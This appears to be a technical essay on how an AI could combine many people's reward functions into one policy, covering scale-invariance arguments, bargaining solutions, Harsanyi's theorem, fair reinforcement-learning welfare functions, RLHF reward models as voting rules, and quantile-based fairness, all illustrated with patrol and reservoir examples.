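The best reply is to accept much of this criticism but limit where it applies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that reward functions can be appropriate in narrow contexts where people are willing to trade off their values, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They also accept that preferences are useful evidence of values. Several of their strongest arguments, about intractable computation and the concentration of power, are against a single AI that optimises for all of humanity. Running a dam or a patrol is much more like planning a trip than like optimising for all of humanity. Policy aggregation also does not need the comparisons between people that they find doubtful, at least if the rule uses only each person's own ranking of policies.

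Norms also tend to leave a choice open. The law might require a minimum flow below the dam and a maximum level behind it, but infinitely many ways of operating the gates would satisfy both. Farmers and shore-dwellers would still disagree about which to use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people fail to agree, each party can often run its own AI, provided that the effects on others are small. That is impossible here because the parties share one lake and one set of gates. Combining the two approaches seems more promising, with negotiated norms fixing which policies are permissible and an aggregation rule choosing among them.

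Even then, the formulation has two weaknesses. First, real negotiators can walk away, and Critch observes that they will judge any proposal against the best they could get without an agreement. The formulation leaves out this alternative, so a rule may return a policy that some people would rather refuse. The second weakness is more basic. An aggregation rule needs a reward function from each person, and the person who cannot rank freedom against security can't supply one. Whoever infers one on her behalf will have to make that trade-off for her before aggregation begins.

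## Can the reward functions be combined into one?

Suppose everyone does have a reward function and someone has inferred them all. The simplest aggregation rule adds the functions and looks for a policy that is optimal for the total. The AI then faces an ordinary problem with one reward function, so it can plan step by step, and the policy it finds is Pareto optimal. Alamdari and colleagues consider this rule first and reject it because the resulting policy depends on the arbitrary scale of each reward function.

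### The argument from scale

Their argument has three premises:

1. The evidence about a person fixes her reward function at best up to a positive affine transformation. If $R$ fits the evidence, so does $aR + b$ for every positive number $a$ and every constant $b$.
2. The choice of a collective policy should not depend on anything that the evidence leaves open.
3. The policy that maximises the sum can change when one person's $R$ becomes $aR + b$.

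The first premise holds because neither the scale of a reward function nor a constant added to it affects a person's behaviour. Asking Ann about gambles wouldn't reveal the scale or the constant either. *Measure of Morality* (2025) restates the classical theorem that a utility function representing someone's preferences over lotteries is unique only up to a positive affine transformation.

The reward functions don't provide an *interpersonal comparison of utility*, a judgement about whether Ann gains more from a visit to site A than Bob loses by it. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) formalizes this by having the designer first decide which transformations of people's payoffs make no real difference, and then require the social ranking to stay the same under all of them. If the designer allows a separate positive affine transformation of each person's payoffs,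 different people's units are not comparable, and the plain sum fails the requirement.

In the patrol example, Ann's and Bob's returns add up to 1 under always $a$, 1 under always $b$ and 1.2 under always $c$, so an AI that maximizes the sum takes the long route. If we double Ann's rewards, the totals become 2, 1 and 1.8, and the AI visits site A every day. Ann's preferences are the same as before, but Bob's return has dropped from 0.6 to 0. If we multiply her rewards by $k$, the long route has the highest total only while $k$ is between 2/3 and 3/2. Adding a constant to her rewards has no effect on the choice, since it changes the total equally under every policy.

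Maximising the lowest raw return moves the policy the other way. With Ann's rewards doubled, the long route gives her 1.2 and Bob 0.6, so the AI starts to favour Bob. If it takes the long route with probability $x$ and visits site B otherwise, Ann's raw return is $1.2x$ and Bob's is $1 - 0.4x$. Both are 0.75 at $x = 0.625$. On the original scale, Ann's return has fallen from 0.6 to 0.375, while Bob's has risen from 0.6 to 0.75. A person therefore benefits from having small numbers in their reward function under this rule, and large numbers under the other.

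Engineers run into the same problem when they train a language model on several rewards at once. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that if training adds up the raw rewards, rescaling them can reverse which of two outputs it favours. The paper proposes standardising each reward before adding, by subtracting its mean over a group of outputs and dividing by its standard deviation, so that any positive affine transformation of the reward cancels out.

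### Rules that ignore scale without a vote

The remedy in *MO-GRPO* is still a sum, so we should be wary of moving quickly from the argument to voting. At least three well-known rules use the sizes of people's returns and still satisfy the second premise.

*Relative utilitarianism* adds up normalised returns. It rescales each person's returns so that their worst policy gives 0 and their best gives 1, and then maximises

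$$\sum_i \frac{J_i(\pi) - J_i^{\text{worst}}}{J_i^{\text{best}} - J_i^{\text{worst}}},$$

where $J_i^{\text{worst}}$ and $J_i^{\text{best}}$ are person $i$'s returns from those two policies.

Doubling Ann's rewards doubles the top and the bottom of her fraction, so her contribution stays the same.

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, starts from a *disagreement point*, the return $d_i$ that each person would get if the group failed to agree. It selects the policy that maximises the product of the gains, $\prod_i (J_i(\pi) - d_i)$, among those that give nobody less than $d_i$. Doubling Ann's rewards doubles the product under every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Adding a constant to her rewards raises $J_i$ and $d_i$ equally, so her gain doesn't change.

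The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* also uses each person's best return among the policies that nobody would refuse. It picks the Pareto optimal policy that takes everyone the same fraction of the way from their disagreement return to this best return. (With more than two people there may be no such policy, and the usual repair is to make the lowest fraction as high as possible.)

If Ann and Bob both get 0 without an agreement, all three rules choose the long route in the patrol example. The rules differ if the long route spends more time at site A, so that it is worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.4 to Bob.

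| Rule | Policy | Ann's normalised return | Bob's normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | always $c$ | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Nash bargaining solution | $c$ with probability 5/6, otherwise $b$ | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | $c$ with probability 5/7, otherwise $b$ | 0.57 | 0.57 |

No row changes if we double Ann's rewards. The argument from scale therefore rules out the plain sum and the lowest raw return, but it doesn't decide between these three rules or lead to voting by itself. Alamdari and colleagues normalise returns to the range from 0 to 1 in this way, and someone who accepted their argument could simply add the normalised returns.

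The most promising argument against combining the reward functions instead concerns the endpoints of the normalisation, which are each person's best and worst returns. The problem appears if the AI in the original patrol example has a fourth action, locking down site A, which is worth −1 to Ann and 0 to Bob. Every other action dominates it, so no sensible rule would use it. But Ann's worst return is now −1, and her normalised returns become 1 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 0.8 for $c$. Adding Bob's 0, 1 and 0.6 gives totals of 1, 1.5 and 1.4. Adding an option that nobody wants has therefore made relative utilitarianism send the patrol to site B every day.

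*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that relative utilitarianism violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. It also compares three justifications for the endpoints. Dhillon and Mertens assume a set of alternatives so broad that it includes the best and worst that could happen to each person. Segal considers dividing a fixed stock of goods, where receiving nothing is a natural zero. Karni derives the comparison between people from an axiom of impartiality.

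The first two justifications don't apply to a patrol. Ann's worst policy is only the worst that this AI can do to her, which may be a minor nuisance, while Bob's may be a disaster. Karni's approach doesn't require the endpoints to be equally good or bad for everyone, but counting everyone's range equally is then a moral assumption, and the designer should present it as one.

Another way to normalise is to make each person's utilities add up to one. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, observes that papers on computational social choice often assume this, and that many justify it only by citing earlier papers or giving a reason or two. Under this normalisation, a person who likes only one of four options gives it a utility of 1, while a person who likes three of them equally gives each 1/3. People who like fewer options therefore get more say over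 their favourite than they would if everyone's best option counted as 1.

A designer can also introduce a scale by accident. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder by a list of weights on the features of an outcome, rescales every list to have length 1, and averages the lists. This removes each stakeholder's own scale, but the length of a list depends on the units of the features, so the choice of units affects how much influence each stakeholder has. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about years of life gained, and another gives weights of 0.6 to years of life and 0.8 to a second feature. If we measure life in months and rescale again, the first stakeholder's influence grows almost tenfold relative to the second's.

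The two bargaining solutions avoid the problem with the lockdown if the disagreement point stays the same. But somebody has to supply that point, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose that without an agreement the patrol would go on as before, visiting site A on 70% of days and site B on the rest. The disagreement point is then 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob. With a disagreement point of zero, both solutions gave Ann and Bob 0.6 each in the original example. Now they give Ann 0.75 and Bob 0.375, because the old schedule favoured Ann. This is reasonable in a negotiation that Ann could leave, but it's a poor reason for an AI to favour her.

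Each of these rules refers to something beyond the two policies being compared, and Arrow's theorem explains why. It shows that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can accept every combination of rankings, respect unanimity, satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one person a dictator. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) traces this familiar version of the theorem to the second edition of Arrow's monograph. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains if the rule also uses the sizes of each person's utilities but doesn't compare them between people. A rule that ignores the scale of each person's utilities therefore has to get its reference points from other options, as quantiles do.

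The distinction between rescaled sums and voting is also less sharp than it seems. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) relates relative utilitarianism to *range voting*, in which each voter gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins. Relative utilitarianism is range voting in which all voters must use the whole scale and space their scores in proportion to their returns.

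### Harsanyi's theorem and the strength of preferences

Utilitarians reply more ambitiously that any reasonable group preference has to be a sum. They can cite a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. If the group must also prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can be chosen so that all are positive.

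The proof uses the condition on indifference to show that the group's value for a policy can depend only on the list of individual returns, $(J_1, \dots, J_n)$. Because the group ranks lotteries by expected utility, its value for a coin toss between two policies must be halfway between its values for the two. The coin toss also gives each person a return halfway between that person's returns from the two policies. The same reasoning applies to every other probability, so the group's value must be a function of the returns that preserves weighted averages. The only such functions have the form $w_1J_1 + \dots + w_nJ_n + \text{constant}$.

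Harsanyi's condition that the group ranks lotteries by expected utility is the one to doubt. In the patrol example without the long route, a group that values always $a$ and always $b$ equally must, under this condition, place the same value on a coin toss between them. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives Bob a chance, an objection Peter Diamond raised to Harsanyi in 1967. A group that maximises the lower expected return also prefers the coin toss, since it scores the toss at 0.5 and either site alone at 0. It therefore violates Harsanyi's condition, but Diamond's objection seems strong enough to make the violation defensible.

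Weakening the Pareto condition slightly does less to avoid the theorem's conclusion. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the group's utility stays close to a weighted sum when violations of the condition are small. Differences in beliefs are a bigger problem because, as Pitis points out, the theorem assumes that everybody uses the same probabilities.

Even if we accept all the conditions, the theorem doesn't support adding up the rewards as we find them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) stresses that the theorem leaves the choice of weights open. If an inference algorithm doubles Ann's rewards, we can halve her weight and get the same group preference. Relative utilitarianism also has Harsanyi's form, with each person's weight equal to one divided by the range of their returns. So the theorem is consistent with the argument from scale. It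 gives a reason to use some weighted sum, but we can't read the weights off the numbers that an algorithm happened to output.

The more serious utilitarian complaint is that normalisation ignores how strongly people prefer one policy to another. Suppose that one way of running the reservoir would flood a woman's house, while another would make a farmer lose a few sacks of grain, and that neither has more than this at stake. Normalisation gives both of them a range from 0 to 1, so it treats the loss of the house and the loss of the grain as equal. A vote between the two policies would do the same.

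*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) gives a numerical example of such a conflict. One party values a first response at 6 and a second at 0, while two others value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The first party has a quarter of the influence, and the other two share the rest. A rule that adds up the weighted rewards gives the first response $0.25 \times 6 = 1.5$ and the second $0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$, so the first response wins.

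A rule that uses only the probability of preferring one response to the other gives the opposite result. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first party prefers its favourite with probability 0.998, and the others prefer theirs with probability 0.73. Even if we round the first party's probability up to 1, it is only 0.5 above an even split and contributes $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. The two mild preferences contribute $0.75 \times 0.23 = 0.17$. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the second response wins however strongly the first party prefers its favourite.

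The probability of 0.998 does not show that the first party cares more. The probabilities depend only on the product of a person's rewards and how reliably she chooses the better option, so someone with small rewards who chooses carefully produces the same data as someone with large rewards who is often distracted. We could infer intensity from the data only by assuming that everyone is equally careful. Without that assumption, noisy choices don't reveal the scale of a person's rewards, so they don't refute the first premise of the argument from scale.

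The premise therefore holds for data about choices, but there is other evidence. We know that a flooded house is worse than a lost sack of grain without fitting a model to anyone's behaviour, and it would be unreasonable to ignore this because the reward functions don't contain it. Comparisons between people should therefore enter as explicit weights that somebody can defend and others can challenge. This conclusion is much weaker than saying that an AI should never make such comparisons, and it doesn't support adding the reward functions without weights.

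### What weights cannot do

The utilitarian might add that nobody really avoids weights, because every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of returns. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) derives this for two people with shared beliefs. The result holds because the returns that the AI can achieve form a convex body. For a Pareto optimal policy, the points that would be better for everyone lie outside this body and form a convex region of their own, so a straight line (or a plane, if there are more people) separates the two. The slope of the line gives the weights.

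Finding the right weights and running a standard optimiser does not always produce the fair policy a designer wants. In the lopsided patrol, the long route is worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.4 to Bob. Suppose we want the policy that the Nash bargaining solution chose, which takes the long route with probability 5/6 and visits site B otherwise. The weights that make this policy optimal are 3/7 for Ann and 4/7 for Bob. With these weights, always $c$, always $b$ and every mixture of the two score 0.57. Because of this tie, a standard algorithm will usually return one of the two deterministic policies instead of the mixture we want.

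No choice of weights makes the fair mixture the unique optimum. If Ann's weight is raised slightly, always choosing $c$ becomes the only optimum, and if it is lowered slightly, always choosing $b$ does. This problem underlies the remark by Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, that a weighted sum gives no control over how balanced the returns are.

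Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) prove in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, for a broad class of fair objectives, the fair policies are in the *convex coverage set*, the set of policies that maximise some weighted sum of the rewards. But an algorithm that stores one deterministic policy for each set of weights would never find the fair mixture in the patrol example, which belongs to the convex coverage set only because of a tie.

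### Welfare functions in fair reinforcement learning

To produce a balanced policy reliably, the objective has to reward balance. Researchers in fair reinforcement learning therefore use a *welfare function*, usually a nonlinear one, to turn the list of returns into one score.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer use the *generalised Gini* function. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest, $J_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq J_{(n)}$, and takes a weighted sum in which the worse-off count for more:

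$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,J_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0.$$

The weights belong to positions in the order, not to people, so swapping Ann's and Bob's returns leaves the score unchanged. Moving a little return from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score if the amount is smaller than the gap between them. As $w_1$ approaches 1, the function approaches the lowest return, and as the weights become equal, it approaches the average. In the lopsided patrol, the policy "always $c$" scores highest when $w_1$ is below 4/7, and a policy with equal returns of 0.57 scores highest when $w_1$ is above 4/7.

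These properties guarantee fairness only if the returns are comparable. In the original patrol example, with weights of 5/9 for the worse-off person and 4/9 for the better-off, the long route scores 0.6 and always $a$ scores 0.44, so the function picks the long route. If we double Ann's rewards, the long route scores 0.867 and always $a$ scores 0.889. The function, which Siddique and colleagues adopted for fairness, then picks always $a$, which gives Bob nothing.

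Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for *Nash welfare*, the product of the returns. They show that, when each state has at least four actions, it is the only measure, up to an increasing transformation, that satisfies four axioms. The score must rise when a policy improves in the Pareto sense, not depend on people's names, and satisfy a continuity condition. The fourth axiom, a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the comparison of two policies to depend only on the ratio of each person's returns under the two. Generalised Gini welfare fails this axiom, and the lowest return fails both it and the Pareto axiom.

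Much of the result follows from the axiom about ratios, which already makes the rule ignore scale. Doubling Ann's rewards leaves all her ratios unchanged, but adding a constant changes them. If we add 1 to all of Ann's rewards in the original patrol example, maximizing Nash welfare selects a policy that visits site B 58% of the time instead of the long route, and Ann's return on the original scale drops from 0.6 to 0.25. Alamdari and colleagues therefore count Nash welfare among the measures that are sensitive to affine transformations. This is true of the product of raw returns, but not of the Nash bargaining solution, which measures returns from a disagreement point that moves with the constant. In Mandal and Gan's model, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the zero is part of the input, and someone has to make sure that it means the same thing for everyone.

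Under a policy that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's returns, each of $n$ people gets at least $1/n$ of what they would get under the policy that maximises the lowest return. Mandal and Gan show that this bound cannot be improved. They also find that the regret of learning a policy that maximises Nash welfare in an unknown environment, measured as the total shortfall in Nash welfare, can grow exponentially with $n$. Much of this growth comes from the scale of Nash welfare, which can be as large as $H^n$ if each person's return over $H$ steps can be as large as $H$. When divided by $H^n$, their upper bound on regret grows only in proportion to $n$.

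*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) brings the average, Nash welfare and the lowest return into a single family, the *generalised p-means*. For positive returns and $p \leq 1$, the score is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} J_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies as Nash welfare does, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the lowest return. In the lopsided patrol, applying these three to normalised returns gives the same three policies as relative utilitarianism and the two bargaining solutions. With raw returns, only the geometric mean ranks policies the same way whatever the scale of each person's rewards. A designer who uses any other value of $p$ has to normalise first or take responsibility for comparing people's raw returns.

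### The reward model of RLHF as a voting rule

RLHF fits one reward model to the comparisons of many annotators, without anyone writing down a welfare function. How it resolves conflicts between annotators depends on how the model is fitted. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, describe this as voting in which the aggregation rule is the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises.

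We can work out which rule it is in the simplest case. Suppose that annotators compare all pairs of responses equally often and that the reward model may give each response any score it likes. Let $w(y, y')$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives, for every response $y$,

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}} = \sum_{y' \neq y} w(y, y').$$

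The left side is the expected number of comparisons that $y$ wins under the model, and the right side is the number that it actually wins, on average per annotator. A response with a higher score has more expected wins, so ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by wins. Ranking by wins is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a response one point for every other response she ranks below it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, credit the connection to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

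The Borda count can rank another response above the one that a majority likes best. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, and 40% in the order Y, Z, X. On average, X wins 1.2 comparisons per annotator, Y wins 1.4 and Z wins 0.4. The reward model therefore scores Y highest, although 60% of annotators like X best. If we delete Z from the data, X scores highest. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* attributes this dependence on Z to the standard fit, which gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives to satisfy Arrow's other conditions.

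If all annotators prefer Y to Z, the Borda count at least ranks Y above Z, because Y gets more points than Z from each of them. But a real reward model has to score responses that were not in its training data, so it computes scores from features of the responses, which limits the combinations of scores it can give. Ge and colleagues prove that when the score is a linear function of the features, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide range of convex losses, can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

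Their counterexample, in the version retold in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), uses two numerical features, $x$ and $y$. Two thirds of the annotators judge a response by $x + y$, and the other third by $-x$. The training data contain responses at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The first group ranks them in this order and the second in reverse. Because the two rankings are exact opposites, the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, and the only linear functions that give these responses evenly spaced scores are multiples of $x$. The fitted reward is about $0.47x$.

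Suppose we add a near-copy of each response, with the copy of (0, 0) at (−0.001, 0.002). Both groups value this copy at 0.001, so everyone prefers it to the original. The fit hardly changes because the new responses are so close to the old ones, so the model scores the copy at about −0.0005 and ranks it below the original.

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the reward model's parameters. When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, a very large difference in scores would produce a high loss whichever response scored higher, so the disagreement keeps the parameters small. Training then fits these small parameters mainly to the comparisons that affect the loss most, which tend to be those between very different responses. The unanimous comparison is between two almost identical responses, so getting it wrong adds very little to the loss.

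The mistake is harmless in the training data for the same reason, but a linear model makes the same mistake on a larger scale outside that data. If a new prompt allows responses at (0, 0) and (−10, 20), both groups prefer the second by 10 points, but the model still picks the first.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Changing the data is more promising. If the comparisons point in all directions of the feature space equally often and all have the same length, then under suitable assumptions a linear reward respects unanimity again. Real comparisons will rarely be distributed this way, but a designer could reweight them to bring them closer.

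An and colleagues instead change the rule, designing losses that imitate majority-based voting rules, so that which option a majority prefers matters more than the size of the majority. In their table of axioms, they list the Bradley–Terry loss and all majority-based rules as respecting unanimity. But Ge and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the Bradley–Terry loss can violate unanimity and every rule that uses only majorities must sometimes do so.

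Ge and colleagues propose a rule that first enforces every unanimous comparison and then, as far as a linear reward allows, ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The rule also reproduces the majority's ranking whenever there is one that a linear reward can express. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm. It violates the two conditions less often than the Bradley–Terry fit on synthetic and real data, but the paper leaves open how to run it efficiently with many responses.

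How much this matters depends on who the voters are. Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each treated as a voter. It would be hard to justify giving a lower score to a response that was both more helpful and less harmful. Thousands of annotators rarely all agree on a comparison. With them, the more common problem is probably that a response most people like best can lose because of which other responses were in the data. This can happen even with an unrestricted reward model.

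## Ranking policies by volume

Voting doesn't require comparing Ann's units of reward with Bob's, because a ballot records only how each person ranks the options. But there can be too many policies to rank, even if the ballot lists only deterministic ones. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions in each of $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, there are $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ deterministic policies. The warehouse simulation by Alamdari and colleagues has 243 states and 6 actions, so each ballot would have $6^{243}$ entries, or about $10^{189}$, which is more than any computer could write out. The ballot would also omit every compromise that chooses actions at random.

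Alamdari and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the volume of sets of policies instead of counting the policies in them. They treat each policy as a point in a geometric body. To evaluate a policy for Ann, they measure the share of the body's volume occupied by policies she likes less.

### Policies as points in a body

The points are the occupancy measures that Ju and colleagues used for planning. With discounting, early steps count for more in the frequencies $d(s,a)$. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the standard definition for that case:

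$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

With or without discounting, the frequencies add up to 1. (Alamdari and colleagues start the discounted sum at $t=1$, which would make the total $\gamma$. This is probably a slip, since their other formulas need a total of 1.)

Not every list of frequencies that adds up to 1 is possible, because the AI cannot be in a state more often than it arrives there. For long-run averages, every state $s$ must satisfy

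$$\sum_a d(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} \mathcal{P}(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

The left side is how often the AI is in $s$, and the right side is how often it arrives. With discounting, the constraint becomes

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,d_{\text{init}}(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} \mathcal{P}(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a'),$$

where $d_{\text{init}}$ is the starting distribution over states. It is as if the process restarted with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step.

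Suppose a single site is either normal or risky, and each day the AI checks it or waits. A check makes the site normal the next day. If the AI waits, a normal site turns risky with probability one half and a risky site stays risky. The flow constraint then simplifies to

$$\tfrac12\,d(\text{normal}, \text{wait}) = d(\text{risky}, \text{check}),$$

so the site turns risky as often as a check restores it. If the AI waits while the site is normal and checks when it is risky, the site is normal on two thirds of days and risky on one third.

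The set of all occupancy measures is a polytope, a convex body with flat faces, because the flow constraints are linear equations and the only other conditions are that the frequencies add up to 1 and none is negative. For the warehouses, each occupancy measure has 1,458 coordinates, one for each state-action pair, and 243 independent equations reduce the polytope to 1,215 dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, as *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) notes, so there may be far too many to list. A computer doesn't need to list them, because the equations and inequalities already describe the polytope.

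As before, dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total frequency of $s$ turns a point back into a policy. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates a theorem from Puterman's textbook that this works for every point in the discounted polytope, with any choice of action allowed in states the policy never reaches. Alamdari and colleagues choose actions uniformly at random in those states. Policies that differ only in states they never reach have the same frequencies, so they count as one point.

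In the average case, one policy can have more than one occupancy measure. Suppose the AI checks the site while it is normal and waits while it is risky. A site that starts normal then stays normal forever, and a site that starts risky stays risky, so the policy has two possible occupancy measures. The point halfway between them satisfies every constraint, but recovering a policy from it gives the same policy, which never produces those frequencies from a known starting state. The correspondence between policies and occupancy measures is exact if every policy eventually circulates within one set of states regardless of where it starts, an assumption that Luo and Pappas also made. In this example the problem affects only one edge of the polytope, which has no area, so it doesn't change any volumes, though an aggregation rule could still return a point on that edge.

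We use occupancy measures as coordinates instead of action probabilities because, as Mandal and Gan point out, a person's return is not linear in action probabilities. Suppose someone gets a reward of 1 on every day that the site is normal. Waiting when the site is normal and checking when it is risky gives her 2/3, and always waiting gives her 0 in the long run. If we average the two policies' action probabilities, the AI checks a risky site half the time, and her return is 1/2. If we average their occupancy measures, the resulting policy checks a risky site a quarter of the time, and her return is 1/3, halfway between 2/3 and 0. In the polytope, each person's return is linear, a dot product $J_i = \langle d, R_i\rangle$, so the policies that give her the same return lie on a flat slice.

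### Quantiles

Write $\mathcal{O}$ for the occupancy polytope. Person $i$'s *quantile function* gives the share of its volume on which her return is at most $v$:

$$F_i(v) = \frac{\text{vol}\{d \in \mathcal{O} : \langle d, R_i\rangle \le v\}}{\text{vol}(\mathcal{O})}.$$

The quantile of a policy $\pi$ for person $i$ is $F_i(J_i(\pi))$, the probability that a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope is no better for her than $\pi$. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda score of a response similarly, as the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn competitor.

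Any positive affine transformation of a person's rewards leaves her quantiles the same, because it doesn't change how she ranks policies. Ties also make no difference, because the policies that give her exactly the same return as $\pi$ form a slice with no volume. The exception is a person who is indifferent between all policies, and Alamdari and colleagues exclude such people.

In the patrol example, the polytope is a triangle, so volume means area. Its corners are the policies "always $a$", "always $b$" and "always $c$". Ann's return is 1 at corner $a$, 0 at corner $b$ and 0.6 at corner $c$.

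For $v$ up to 0.6, the policies that give Ann at most $v$ form a smaller triangle at corner $b$. Along the edge from $b$ to $a$, her return rises from 0 to 1, so the smaller triangle covers a fraction $v$ of that edge. Along the edge from $b$ to $c$, it rises only to 0.6, so the triangle covers a fraction $v/0.6$. Its share of the total area is the product of these fractions. Above 0.6, it is easier to subtract the small triangle at corner $a$ that contains the policies she likes better. This gives

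$$F_{\text{Ann}}(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{v^2}{0.6} & \text{for } 0 \le v \le 0.6,\\[2ex] 1-\dfrac{(1-v)^2}{0.4} & \text{for } 0.6 \le v \le 1. \end{cases}$$

Bob has the same function, since his rewards are Ann's with the sites swapped.

| Policy | Ann's return | Ann's quantile | Bob's return | Bob's quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half $a$, half $c$ | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
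| Always $c$ | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| One third each | 0.53 | 0.474 | 0.53 | 0.474 |
| Half $a$, half $b$ | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.5 | 0.417 |

For each person, the long route is at least as good as 60% of all policies, while a coin toss between the two sites beats only about 42%. The long route's quantile equals its return only in special cases like this one, a triangle with returns from 0 to 1.

Alamdari and colleagues call a policy $q$-quantile fair if it is among everyone's "top $q$-fraction of policies", but their formula requires $F_i(J_i(\pi)) \ge q$ for every person, which means the policy is at least as good as a share $q$ of the others. For $q = 0.9$, the policy only has to be in each person's top 90% under the wording, but has to be in the top 10% under the formula. The wording and formula for one of their voting rules differ in the same way. Their proofs follow the formulas, so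 a higher quantile is always better for the person.

### The shape of the quantile function

The slope of $F_i$ at $v$ is the density of returns, which is proportional to the size of the slice where person $i$'s return is exactly $v$. For Ann, the slices are line segments across the triangle. They lengthen steadily as her return rises to 0.6, where the segment passes through corner $c$, and then shorten.

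Every occupancy polytope has this single peak, because it is convex. Take one slice where a person's return is $v_1$ and another where it is $v_2$. The midpoint between any point of the first and any point of the second also lies in the polytope, and her return there is $(v_1+v_2)/2$. The middle slice therefore contains all these midpoints. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a lower bound on how much room they take up. If the slices have $m$ dimensions and $A(v)$ is the volume of the slice at $v$, then

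$$A\!\left(\tfrac{v_1+v_2}{2}\right)^{1/m} \ge \tfrac12 A(v_1)^{1/m} + \tfrac12 A(v_2)^{1/m}.$$

The $m$-th root of the slice's volume is thus a concave function of $v$, so the volume cannot fall and then rise again. $F_i$ therefore gets steeper until the volume peaks and flatter after that.

The same gain in return therefore raises a person's quantile most near the peak. If Ann's return rises from 0.55 to 0.65, her quantile rises by 0.19, but a rise from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.025. Someone whose best policy is far better for her than her second best may find this unfair, because the difference in quantile depends on how many policies lie between the two rather than on how much she would gain.

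Alamdari and colleagues work out another case in one of their proofs. The AI has two actions in each state, and the next state is random whichever action it takes. One person cares about only two states and wants a particular action in each. If $v$ is the sum of the probabilities that the AI takes her preferred action in these states, then $F(v) = v^2/2$ up to $v = 1$ and $F(v) = 1-(2-v)^2/2$ for larger $v$. If the AI always takes her preferred action in one state and takes it half the time in the other, $v$ is 1.5. Her normalised return is then 3/4, but her quantile is 7/8.

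### Estimating the volumes

No such formula is available for a polytope with 1,215 dimensions. Alamdari and colleagues use a randomised algorithm by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan (1991), which approximates the volume of a convex body as closely as desired in polynomial time. They also need the inverse of $F_i$, which gives the return a person must get to reach a given quantile. Since $F_i$ never decreases, they can find this return by binary search, estimating $F_i$ at the middle of the range and discarding the half that doesn't contain the return at each step. Ten estimates locate the return to within a thousandth of the original range.

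In their experiments, they use a simpler method. They draw 500,000 random policies, compute each person's return from each policy, and fit a generalised logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the results. This took less than two hours per instance with 20 parallel processes. If the draws are uniform and independent, the share of sampled policies below a given return differs from the true share by less than 0.001 on average, whatever the number of dimensions.

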